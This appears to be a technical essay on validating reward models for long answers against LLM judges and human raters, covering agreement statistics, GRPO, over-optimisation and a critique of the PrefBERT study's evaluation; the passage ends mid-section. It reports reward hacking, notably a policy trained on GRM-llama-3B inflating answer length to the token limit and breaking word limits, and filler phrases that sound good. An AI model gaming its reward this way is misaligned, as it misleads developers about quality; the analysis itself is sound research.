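# Checking reward models for long outputs against language-model judges and human raters

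## What a reward model is and how its agreement with people is measured

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a numerical score. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate sample answers, and the reward model learns to predict their verdicts. Developers then train a second language model, the policy, to write answers that score well. The method suits tasks where people can recognize good work but cannot write down a rule for it. Long-form outputs such as stories, explanations and research reports fit this description well, since they run from a paragraph to many pages and nobody can check their quality against one correct solution.

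This also makes the reward hard to check. A developer can check a reward for correct arithmetic against the right answers, but can only compare a reward for short stories with other opinions. Those opinions come from human raters or from an LLM judge, a language model prompted or fine-tuned to score a text or choose between texts. A claim that a reward model is "80% accurate" is therefore about its agreement with particular raters or judges, on a particular set of texts, by a particular measure. The figure can change considerably if any of these is different.

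### Learning from pairs and from ratings

The usual way to train a reward model owes much to OpenAI's work on summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had labellers pick the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, about 65,000 times in all. They then took a language model that could already write summaries, added a layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to give the chosen summary the higher number.

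The arithmetic rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use to rank players from the results of paired contests. It turns a difference in scores into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. For each pair in the training data the loss is

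loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.31 when the model scores the preferred text one point above the other, and 1.31 when it scores it one point below. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, which raises the score of the text the labeller chose relative to the other.

The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it. A raw score therefore means nothing by itself, and scores for answers to different prompts are not strictly comparable. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

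A reward model can also be trained by regression instead of on comparisons. Raters mark each text separately, say from 1 to 5, and the model learns to predict the mark, typically by minimising the squared error. Böhm and colleagues did something like this in 2019, learning a reward from human ratings of 2,500 news summaries. Ratings record how good each text is, whereas a comparison picks a winner even when both stories are terrible. But raters need to use the scale in the same way, and a coarse scale produces many ties.

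### LLM judges, and why long outputs need both

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, describe the main ways to use a language model as a judge. In pairwise scoring, the judge compares two answers to a question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise scoring, it rates one answer on a scale. In both cases, the developer can give it a reference solution, which helps mostly with mathematics. The judge can give reasons for its decision, and the developer can change the criterion by changing the prompt. A reward model, by contrast, scores each answer separately and gives no reasons. *JudgeBench* (2024) counts the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one.

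Language-model judges have known faults, some of which directly affect how they judge long texts. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 two similar answers in both orders, it reached the same verdict in 65% of cases. The rate was 86% on mathematics and coding questions, but 42% on writing and 36% on the humanities. To correct for this, they ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only when the verdicts matched. They also padded 23 answers by inserting a reworded copy of a list the answer already contained. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 rated the padded version better 91% of the time, and GPT-4 only 9%. These models date from 2023, so the rates are out of date, but the same kinds of error are still worth checking for.

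Training needs more scores than human labellers can provide, especially for outputs as long as reports. Stiennon and colleagues ran their policy for a million episodes, each ending in a summary that needed a reward. Automatic measures that count words shared with a reference text are fast enough, but they are poor measures of quality. ROUGE, the standard measure for summaries, agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on text from the supervised models and about 50%, no better than chance, on text from the policy trained with human feedback. A language-model judge that compares answers in pairs does better but gets expensive, because eight answers to one prompt make 28 pairs, or 56 calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

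It therefore makes sense to use the reward model inside the training loop, have the judge check a larger sample than people could get through, and have people read a smaller sample to find out whether the judge can be trusted. These roles can overlap, because a judge's score can also serve as the reward.

### Three comparisons, before and after training

Agreement can be measured between any two of the reward model, the language-model judge and the human raters, and it is easy to report one of these three agreements as if it were another. Agreement between the reward model and people is the one that matters for training on human preferences. Agreement between the judge and people shows whether the judge can replace human raters. Agreement between the reward model and the judge is the easiest to compute and the weakest evidence, particularly when the same judge labelled the reward model's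 training data, because it then mostly measures how well the reward model learned to reproduce the judge's labels. PrefBERT, a small reward model for long answers, is a useful case because both GPT-4 and people rated the outputs of models trained with it.

How often a reward model agrees with people cannot be calculated from its agreement with a judge and the judge's agreement with people alone. Suppose the reward model picks the same text as the judge in 80% of pairs, and the judge picks the same text as people in 80%. If the two sets of disagreements are independent, the reward model matches people in 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If the disagreements never overlap, it matches people in 60% of pairs, and if they coincide exactly, it matches in 100%.

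Shared bias is more worrying, because a reward model and a judge that both favour longer outputs will agree on pairs where both are wrong. Stiennon and colleagues found this bias in a reward model. They had labellers edit summaries to improve them. When the edit shortened the summary, their larger reward model preferred the improved version about two times in three, while people preferred it about three times in four.

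The other distinction is when the check happens. A check on fixed answers compares the reward with labels on texts that someone collected before training. A check on the trained policy lets the policy train on the reward first, then has judges or people rate what it writes. Stiennon and colleagues did both, and they measured how often labellers agreed with each other on the same kinds of text:

| Source of the summaries | Reward model with labeller | Labeller with labeller |
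|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model | 70.8% ± 1.8 | 68.6% ± 1.7 |
| 6.7B supervised model | 69.7% ± 1.1 | 70.8% ± 2.6 |
| 6.7B policy after training on the reward | 62.3% ± 2.1 | 60.4% ± 5.9 |
| 6.7B supervised model, news articles | 66.5% ± 1.3 | 66.9% ± 4.3 |

(The figures are for their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, and in each row one model wrote both summaries in every pair.)

The reward model's agreement with labellers fell from about 70% to 62% on text it helped to produce, but the labellers' agreement with each other fell by about as much. Once a policy writes consistently decent summaries, two samples from it are harder to tell apart. The human figure has a margin of error of nearly six points, so the reward model may also have become somewhat less accurate, but the raw drop does not prove it.

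Rating the policy's text against an outside standard avoids this problem. Labellers preferred the trained 1.3B policy's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Correcting for length lowered the 6.7B policy's preference rate by around five points, but it was still about 65%.

### Measures of agreement

Pairwise accuracy, the simplest measure, is the share of text pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the text that the reference label marks as better. Random guessing gives 50%. Accuracy depends heavily on which pairs are chosen. In the summarisation study, agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from about 65%, for the weakest labellers on two samples from one trained policy, to about 85%, for the best labellers on the easiest comparisons. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement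 with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap between the two competing models widened. An accuracy of 85% on pairs with a clear winner can therefore be a worse result than 70% on close pairs.

Rank correlation compares two whole orderings. Kendall's tau takes the number of pairs that both orderings rank the same way, subtracts the number they rank in opposite ways, and divides by the total number of pairs. Without ties, it is pairwise accuracy on another scale (tau = 2 × accuracy − 1), so an accuracy of 80% becomes a tau of 0.6. Spearman's rho correlates the rank positions, so one large misplacement lowers it more than several small ones. Both measures range from −1 to 1.

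The correlation between a reward model's scores and human ratings depends on what is ranked. If a developer pools answers to many prompts, a reward model can correlate well with people by learning that some prompts draw better answers than others, even if it orders the answers to each prompt no better than chance. Ranking whole systems also hides disagreement. GPT-4's win rates for six chatbots closely followed the human win rates, although GPT-4 and a human differed on about a third of individual votes when ties were counted.

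Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. With p_o the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected from two raters who choose independently at their usual rates,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Suppose two raters agree on 80% of pairs and each prefers the first text 70% of the time. By chance, they would both pick the first text in 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7) and both pick the second in 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so chance agreement is 58%. This gives κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. If each rater had picked the first text half the time, chance agreement would be 50% and the same 80% agreement would give κ = 0.60.

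When one label dominates, correcting for chance lowers the agreement score sharply. In an example from *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators assigned items to one of two classes. In the Danish portion, pairs of annotators agreed 89% of the time on average, but Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero. These figures imply chance agreement of about 85%, which happens when one class receives about 92% of the labels. Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement is less affected by skewed labels, was 0.88 for the same data. Both values are correct, because the annotators rarely disagreed but the data contained few cases that could show whether they were able to tell the classes apart.

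Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

This agreement coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level, and it can be negative. It can handle any number of raters and missing ratings, which helps when each rater has time for only a few long texts. The analyst can also choose how much each disagreement counts, so that a 4 against a 5 counts less than a 1 against a 5.

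Alpha is lower when one rater scores consistently higher than another, even if both rank the outputs identically, which matters when checking reward models. Suppose one rater gives four stories 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a second gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their rank correlation is 1, but alpha, computed with squared differences, is 0.71. Whether the second rater's generosity should count depends on what the scores are for. For this sort of reason, *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) sorts the available measures by type of task. It also recommends reporting confidence intervals and examining the pattern of disagreements alongside the single figure.

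### Human–human agreement as a baseline

When people agree with each other on 69% of pairs, a model that agrees with them on 70% of the same pairs does about as well as a person. Human–human agreement is therefore the natural baseline for a reward model or a judge.

Zheng and colleagues made the comparison famous. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on six chatbots' answers to the 80 two-turn questions of their MT-Bench benchmark, and counted how often GPT-4 sided with a randomly chosen person. For the first turn:

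| | All votes, ties included (chance 33%) | Votes without ties (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, pairwise, with a human | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4, pointwise, with a human | 60% | 85% |
| Human with human | 63% | 81% |

The widely quoted figures are 85% agreement between pairwise GPT-4 and people, and 81% between people. They exclude every comparison in which either side declared a tie or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed, which was more than a third of the pairwise comparisons between GPT-4 and people. When those are included, the pairwise judge's lead shrinks to three points, and the pointwise judge agrees with people less often than people agree with each other. On the second turn, with ties included, people agreed with each other 67% of the time and with the pairwise judge 66%. It is fair to say that pairwise GPT-4 agrees with people about as well as another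 person does on these questions, but not that it does better.

Can a model exceed human–human agreement at all? One school of thought says roughly no. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) took as its main hypothesis that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. The arithmetic shows otherwise. Suppose every pair has a truly better text, and two raters each find it with probability a, erring independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

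agreement = a² + (1 − a)².

If two raters agree on 73% of pairs, a is about 0.84. A perfect model, which always picks the better text, would then agree with one rater on about 84% of pairs. This is 11 points higher than the agreement between two raters, because only one rater's noise lowers the model's score.

This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If raters were instead unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split by taste on the other 54%, they would still agree 73% of the time (0.46 + 0.27), but no model could beat 73%, because any answer on the split pairs matches half the raters. In general, if a share q of people favour the more popular text, two people agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², and a model that picks the favourite matches a person with probability q, which is never smaller. When human agreement is 73%, the true ceiling is therefore between 73% and 84%,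 depending on how much disagreement comes from slips rather than taste. It is probably nearer the lower end for fiction than for, say, summaries.

The summary results look like the slips case. Labellers in the training data agreed with each other 72% of the time. On the pairs where enough labellers overlapped, taking the majority of three raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, close to the 78% expected if errors were independent and researchers were as fallible as labellers. In one set, the reward model matched researchers on 78.0% of pairs, compared with 77.7% for a single labeller and 84.4% for a panel of labellers.

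*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites a clearer case of models outperforming people, in which Richie and colleagues found an F1 score (an accuracy measure that balances misses against false alarms) of 67% for the models and 57% for humans. The paper also warns that when labels are very uncertain, everyone's expected accuracy falls towards the same low value, so the test can no longer distinguish experts from novices. Matching people on pairs where they barely agree is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is good.

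The rate at which people agree with each other also varies. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, about 80% on the easiest, and about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons. The company's labellers had detailed instructions, paid training and regular feedback, and the company dropped the weakest performers. The summaries were also short, under 48 tokens or about two sentences, so agreement on them is a poor guide to what a developer can expect on ten-page reports.

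### What a training step takes from a score

Agreement measures treat every score alike, but training uses only part of the information in a score. The clearest illustration is GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, which the DeepSeekMath work introduced and which many later systems use. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and each answer gets an advantage:

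advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. With the population standard deviation, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), four answers A to D come out like this:

| Scores for A, B, C, D | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 3, 5, 7, 9 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
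| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2, 7, 6, 8 | −1.65, 0.55, 0.11, 0.99 |
| 5.0, 5.0, 5.0, 5.1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |

In the second row every score is one point too high, but the formula gives the same results, so a constant bias does no harm. When all four scores are equal, the policy learns nothing from them. (The formula would then divide zero by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) does.) *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) describes the same lack of signal on hard reasoning problems, where most answers in a group get a reward of 0. For long outputs, this is an argument against coarse scales, because a judge that gives nearly every decent essay a 4 out of 5 may agree well with people and still leave the policy with little to learn from.

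In the fourth row, the bias varies between answers. Answer B gets three extra points, perhaps for being long, which moves it from below the group's average to above it. Training now reinforces B when it should have discouraged it, and barely reinforces C, which it should have encouraged. Training therefore depends on the order and relative spacing of the scores within one prompt, but not on their average level.

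The last row shows a side effect of dividing by the standard deviation. An answer that scores a tenth of a point above three equal answers gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it had led by three points. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, notes that the division gives extra weight to prompts whose answers barely differ in score. If the small differences in a reward model's scores are noise, GRPO trains on them as strongly as it would on real differences in quality.

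Pairwise accuracy among answers to the same prompt, preferably answers from the policy itself, is therefore the measure closest to what GRPO uses. Alpha can fall because of an offset in the reward that training would cancel, and a correlation pooled over prompts can rise because of differences between prompts that training doesn't use.

### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

A policy trained on a reward will learn whatever raises it, including features that were only correlated with quality in the training data. Reward hacking is when a policy raises its reward without the improvement the reward was meant to measure. Over-optimisation is the stage at which this starts to reduce quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the regime where a higher proxy reward strictly lowers the true one.

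In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, some much more heavily than others, and had labellers compare the resulting summaries with the reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, the labellers' preference for them fell but the reward model's predicted preference did not, and with the heaviest training the reward was anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences. Summaries from an overtrained policy were long and odd, but they still gave the rough gist of the post.

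Human labels were too expensive to map that curve in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This model was the gold judge, which stands in for true quality and which the policy never trains on. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on those labels and served as proxies. Gao and colleagues then optimised against each proxy and measured how the gold judge's score changed.

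They pushed in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, which involves no training: the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. To measure how far either method had moved the policy from its starting point they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a distance between probability distributions, which for best-of-n is simply log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing from 1,000 answers gives about 5.9. With d the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

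best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy (this α has nothing to do with Krippendorff's). Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n the peak comes at d = α/2β, and anything beyond it makes the answers worse by the gold judge's lights. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula with data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000, and it held. Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

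Suppose a proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting answers with high proxy scores then partly selects for lucky noise, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy, half as fast if the gold score and the noise have equal variance, but it never falls. The measured gold scores did fall, so noise cannot be the only cause. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy drifting into text unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Labels on a fixed set of answers from before the policy is trained can reveal the noise, but they are poorly suited to revealing the drift because the policy has not yet produced the texts it will drift into.

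Fixed-answer checks can still be useful. Gao and colleagues found what they called weak evidence that proxy reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever combination of model size and data produced that loss. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites work from 2024 that found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a reward model.

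The gold judge in this experiment was a reward model with the same architecture as the proxies, so they may share blind spots that a person would notice. The experiment also treated the gold judge's scores as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out another source of over-optimisation, the gap between the label a person gives and what the person actually wanted, as when a labeller picks an answer that only appears to do the job. That gap is presumably wider for a ten-page report than for a two-sentence summary, because a rater can verify much less of the report.

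## A small reward model for long answers, rated by GPT-4 and by people

In June 2025, a group at the University of Maryland published PrefBERT, a reward model for answers of a few paragraphs. With 150 million parameters, it is far smaller than the language models it helps to train. The group trained policies on PrefBERT and on three rival rewards, then had both GPT-4 and people rate the results. GPT-4 rated two of the policies equally, but people clearly preferred one of them. The other wrote answers almost three times as long.

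### How PrefBERT scores an answer

In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained PrefBERT on ratings rather than comparisons. Each of the roughly 19,000 training examples has a reference answer, a generated answer, and a score from 1 to 5 for the generated answer's quality relative to the reference.

They started from ModernBERT, a small model that reads text but doesn't write it. It reads the two answers joined end to end and turns them into a list of numbers, h. One more layer, with weights w and a constant b, turns that list into a score:

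score = σ(w · h + b)

The σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model, used here only to keep the score between 0 and 1. The target is the human-scale mark converted to that range by (mark − 1)/4, so a 4 becomes 0.75. If PrefBERT predicts 0.55 for an answer marked 4, the loss is (0.55 − 0.75)² = 0.04.

PrefBERT's input does not include the question. If the question asks for 66 words, only the length of the reference answer can indicate this. The loss also treats each mark separately, so it doesn't directly train PrefBERT to rank several answers to the same question correctly, which GRPO needs from a reward. Li and colleagues held back a fifth of their rated examples as a test set, which could have shown how closely PrefBERT's scores follow the marks, but they report no result on it.

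### Three rival rewards

Like PrefBERT, two of the three other methods compare the answer with a reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so it can credit synonyms. The third method, GRM-llama-3B, is a conventional Bradley–Terry reward model that scores the answer using the question and no reference. It has 20 times as many parameters as PrefBERT and was trained on about 80,000 preference examples. Li and colleagues chose it because it was the best of the smallest models on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

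They illustrate the difference with one prompt, which asks for a 66-word appeal to sign a petition to save the television series *The Exorcist*. Li and colleagues give these scores for two answers:

| | 688-word answer | 58-word answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating (1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| GRM-llama-3B | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| PrefBERT | 0.45 | 0.82 |

GRM-llama-3B scores the answer that is ten times too long above the other one, and BERTScore does the same by a narrow margin. PrefBERT ranks the two correctly by a wide margin, but its score of 0.45 for the overlong answer converts to a rating of 2.8, while the human rater gave that answer a 1. The paper compares PrefBERT's own scores with human ratings of the same answers only here, and one hand-picked pair is very little evidence of accuracy.

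Li and colleagues used GRPO to train two small Qwen2.5 policies, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, on each of the four rewards. Each policy generated four answers per prompt, of up to 1,024 tokens each. The roughly 29,500 training prompts came from ELI5 (questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations), Alpaca (instructions answered by an older OpenAI model) and LongForm (human-written documents, with instructions that a language model wrote to fit them). Answers in these collections average 185 words. For comparison, the group also trained both models by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate the reference answers.

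During training, the ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 and the BERTScore reward by 0.25. Li and colleagues suggest that these signals may have been too weak for the model to learn much from. But a small increase doesn't necessarily mean a weak signal, because GRPO cancels the scale of the reward. More likely, the differences in reward between the four answers to each question were mostly unrelated to quality.

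### GPT-4's ranking and the human ranking

GPT-4 read each answer beside its reference, gave some reasoning, and marked it from 1 to 5. It did this for the full test set of 3,346 prompts. People used the same scale and the same criteria on a sample that Li and colleagues put at 150 prompts, for seven of the systems:

| System | GPT-4 mean (rank) | Human mean (rank) | Human marks of 4 or 5 | Average words |
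|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, no further training | 4.13 (1) | 3.61 (1) | 57% | 220 |
| 3B trained on GRM-llama-3B | 3.99 (2) | 2.55 (6) | 32% | 710 |
| 3B trained on PrefBERT | 3.98 (3) | 3.36 (2) | 51% | 258 |
| 3B, no further training | 3.59 (4) | 3.21 (5) | 38% | 194 |
| 3B trained on BERTScore | 3.49 (5) | 3.23 (4) | 41% | 180 |
| 3B trained on ROUGE-L | 3.37 (6) | 3.31 (3) | 42% | 182 |
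| 3B, supervised fine-tuning | 2.59 (7) | 1.93 (7) | 13% | 146 |

Human raters scored the model trained on GRM-llama-3B considerably lower than the untrained model. A developer who had only GPT-4's scores would conclude that GRM-llama-3B and PrefBERT are equally good rewards, and that training on either one clearly improves the model.

With d the difference between a system's two ranks and n the number of systems, Spearman's rho for the two rankings is

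rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

The GRM policy (the 3B model trained on GRM-llama-3B) moves four places, which adds 16 to the sum of squared rank differences. The ROUGE-L policy moves three places and adds 9, and three other systems add 1 each. The sum is 28, so rho = 1 − 168/336 = 0.5. Without the GRM policy, rho for the remaining six systems is about 0.77.

Li and colleagues write that the human results closely follow GPT-4's ranking apart from the GRM policy. I'd put it less strongly, because the correlation of 0.77 depends heavily on two easy cases, the 72B model at the top and the fine-tuned model at the bottom. GPT-4 ranks the untrained 3B model above the BERTScore policy and the BERTScore policy above the ROUGE-L policy, while people rank these three in the opposite order. Their human means differ by only 0.1, so the reversal may be noise, but developers want help with such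 close calls when choosing a reward. Among the untrained 3B model and the four policies trained with GRPO, rho is −0.4.

None of these correlations is precise. Rho has to reach about 0.79 with seven systems, or about 0.89 with six, to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. The 0.5 also depends on GPT-4 scoring the GRM policy 0.01 points above the PrefBERT policy. If those two swapped places, rho would be 0.64. They do swap if the three datasets are weighted by their number of test prompts, which gives 3.96 for PrefBERT and 3.94 for GRM.

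### Length as the explanation

Li and colleagues attribute the split to length bias, the tendency of a reward model or judge to score longer texts higher regardless of quality. They say GRM-llama-3B rewarded length, so the policy learned to write longer answers, which GPT-4 also rated highly but people did not.

By step 60 of training, the GRM policy was writing answers up to the token limit, even though the training prompt asked for concise answers throughout. Its reward then levelled off at about 0.6. This is a plain case of reward hacking, and the longer answers added about ten hours to the training run.

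The evidence about GPT-4 is less direct. Across the seven systems, GPT-4's ranking correlates more strongly with average answer length (0.86) than with the human ranking (0.5). The human ranking's correlation with length is only 0.32. This fits a length bias in GPT-4, but the better systems might also write somewhat longer answers for good reasons, and the top-ranked 72B model averaged just 220 words.

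*Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, an undated and unfinished draft by Liang, Li and colleagues from the same group, supports the same conclusion. They had GPT-4 compare answers directly in pairs and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to its choices. The GRM policy had a strength of 48.75, against 7.62 for the PrefBERT policy and 6.73 for the 72B model. Those strengths imply that GPT-4 would pick the GRM policy's answer over the PrefBERT policy's about 86% of the time. The published paper instead derives its pairwise results from GPT-4's separate marks for each answer, which puts the two policies' strengths much closer, at 13.53 and 11.56. If the draft's figures are sound, the choice between pointwise and pairwise judging made a big difference to how much the long answers gained. But GPT-4's marks also changed between the draft and the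 paper, so something else in the set-up probably changed.

Li and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues for the claim that judges prefer length. The citation fits GPT-4 poorly, because GPT-4 usually didn't favor the padded lists in Zheng and colleagues' test. But that padding only repeated existing content, while a 710-word answer from the GRM policy may add new material, which could be harder for a judge to mark down. GPT-4 gave the high marks even though its instructions told it to value concision and to be as harsh as possible.

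Nobody in this study isolated the effect of length, for instance by shortening the long answers and having GPT-4 rate them again. The long answers had other faults that people could have been reacting to. Liang and colleagues report that the GRM policy broke the word limit every time a prompt set one, and wrote summaries longer than the original passages. Some answers were cut off at the token limit, and some contained Chinese characters.

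The human marks on the Alpaca prompts suggest that these faults mattered. The GRM policy earned a 4 or 5 on 47.5% of its long answers there, the same share as the 72B model, but its mean was only 2.75, so its other answers must have averaged 1.6 or less. This split looks more like a reaction to particular failures than a general dislike of length. If so, GPT-4 erred partly by overlooking broken instructions and missing endings. A developer would fix that differently, by telling the judge to check for them.

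Another difference is that GPT-4 rated one answer at a time, while the annotation tool showed people all seven answers to a question side by side. In that layout, a 710-word answer stands out next to several of around 200 words.

A simple explanation for why the PrefBERT policy didn't also run to the length limit is that its reward uses a reference answer. All three rewards that compare an answer with a reference produced policies whose answers averaged between 180 and 258 words, and only the reward without a reference led to answers that ran to the limit. PrefBERT also differs from GRM-llama-3B in size, training data and loss, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. But a developer who wants to prevent runaway length might get much of the benefit from the reference alone.

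PrefBERT did encourage other habits. The share of answers with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, rose from 29% for the untrained 3B model to 81% for the PrefBERT policy, compared with 47% for the 72B model. The raters often found the formatted answers easier to read. But five of the PrefBERT policy's answers in the appendix begin with "Certainly!", and in one, a promise of a breakdown "ensuring clarity, organization, depth, and insight" comes before any explanation. Such phrases may earn reward by making an answer sound good. Li and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data, so it isn't clear how far this habit would go with more training.

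### How much the human ratings can bear

The human raters were four of the paper's authors. They didn't see the names of the systems, but one system wrote three times as much as the others and another opened with the same word again and again, so anyone who had looked at the outputs during development could probably have recognised both.

Neither the paper nor the draft reports how often the four raters agreed with each other, so we can't compare GPT-4's disagreement with them to their disagreement among themselves. However, each rater marked all seven answers to a prompt, so a generous rater would have raised every system's score together.

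The human results also contain errors. The PrefBERT policy's mean is 3.55 on ELI5, 3.6 on LongForm and 3.5 on Alpaca, but the paper reports an overall mean of 3.36. No average of those three numbers can be below 3.5. The share of its answers marked 4 or 5 has the same problem, with 60%, 55% and 55% on the three datasets but 51.0% overall. If the per-dataset figures are correct, the overall mean should be about 3.55 and the paper understates its result.

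The sample size is uncertain too. The paper has 150 prompts, 50 from each dataset, whereas the draft has 450, yet the mean scores are the same in both. Neither number fits the results. With 50 answers per dataset, every percentage would have to be a multiple of 2, but the table includes 15%, 55% and 47.5%. Five of the seven overall percentages exactly match a sample of 82 answers per system (13.41%, for example, is 11 out of 82).

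The overall human win rates have a different problem. They are 17.62% for the 72B model, 17.38% for the PrefBERT policy and 17.14% for the ROUGE-L policy, which would mean that people could barely tell the best reward from one that counts shared words. All seven win rates are whole numbers divided by 420, which is the number of comparisons that 20 prompts produce when seven systems are compared in pairs. On that reading, PrefBERT won 73 comparisons and ROUGE-L won 72. The same overall win rates appear in the draft, where the columns for the separate datasets still contain zeros, so the group most likely calculated them early on and never updated them. PrefBERT's lead over ROUGE-L is larger in the win rates by dataset: 21.2% to 15.2% on ELI5, 19.7% to 19.0% on LongForm, and 21.4% to 16.4% on Alpaca.

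The out-of-date figures may also explain a contradiction about the GRM policy. Li and colleagues write that it had the second-lowest human win rate. That is true on each dataset, but in the overall column it is ahead of the untrained model, 14.76% to 12.62%.

The mean human ratings of the PrefBERT and GRM policies differ by 0.81, which is more than sampling error is likely to explain. Even with only 82 answers each and marks spread as widely as a five-point scale allows, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.6. The people in this study therefore did prefer the PrefBERT policy to the GRM policy, though raters with no stake in the outcome might not. PrefBERT's improvement on the untrained model is less certain. Its lead of 13 percentage points in answers marked 4 or 5 has a margin of error of roughly 15 points with 82 answers each, or 11 points with 150, if the two sets of marks are treated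 as independent. Its lead over ROUGE-L is 0.05 on the overall mean and could easily be zero.

The written analysis in the appendix doesn't settle these doubts. One prompt asks for a three-sentence answer about who a certain man is. The reference and the untrained 3B model's answer both describe an Indian film actor, but the PrefBERT policy's answer describes the founder of an online furniture company. The analysis praises the policy's answer for its depth and calls the untrained model's answer generic, although the marking criteria begin by requiring that an answer not contradict the reference. Elsewhere the same appendix marks the untrained model down for factual errors. The reference may itself be wrong, since the 72B language model wrote it. But if the analysis reflects how the authors marked, confident and fluent writing may have earned the PrefBERT policy some of its human marks too.

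### Where PrefBERT's training ratings came from

Li and colleagues say that they trained PrefBERT on human ratings from two existing collections. MOCHA contains medium to long answers, rated mainly for correctness. Prometheus-preference has 200,000 ratings of longer answers, in ten categories such as emotional intelligence. The 19,000 training examples must be a small selection from these, but they don't explain how they chose them. The draft also lists a third collection, PEDANTS.

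The paper doesn't identify the raters in either collection. The Prometheus-preference raters may not have been people, since developers who need 200,000 detailed ratings of long answers usually use a language model such as GPT-4.

If GPT-4 did supply those ratings, then PrefBERT partly reproduces GPT-4's preferences, and GPT-4's approval of the PrefBERT policy mainly shows that PrefBERT learned those preferences. PrefBERT and the GPT-4 judge also both see the reference answer when they rate an answer. The human ratings would then be the only independent evidence that the policy improved.

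The ratings give some support to this worry. GPT-4 rated the PrefBERT policy 0.39 above the untrained model and 0.61 above the ROUGE-L policy, while the same gaps in people's ratings were 0.15 and 0.05. The gap between the best and worst systems was 1.68 in people's ratings and 1.54 in GPT-4's, so people weren't simply using a narrower part of the scale. A judge that scored answers much as PrefBERT does would produce this pattern. The error in PrefBERT's overall human mean might also produce it, since using 3.55 instead of 3.36 raises the human gaps to 0.34 and 0.24.

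However, shared taste can't explain the result for the GRM policy. It would raise GPT-4's ratings of the PrefBERT policy, yet GPT-4 rated the two policies equally.

### A case where judges and people agreed on the direction

People and language-model judges don't always disagree like this. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) defined what counts as a good answer to each prompt before training, and built a reward from those definitions. GPT-5 writes a weighted rubric for each prompt. Another model extracts any requirements that a program can check, such as word counts or forbidden phrases, and writes the code to check them.

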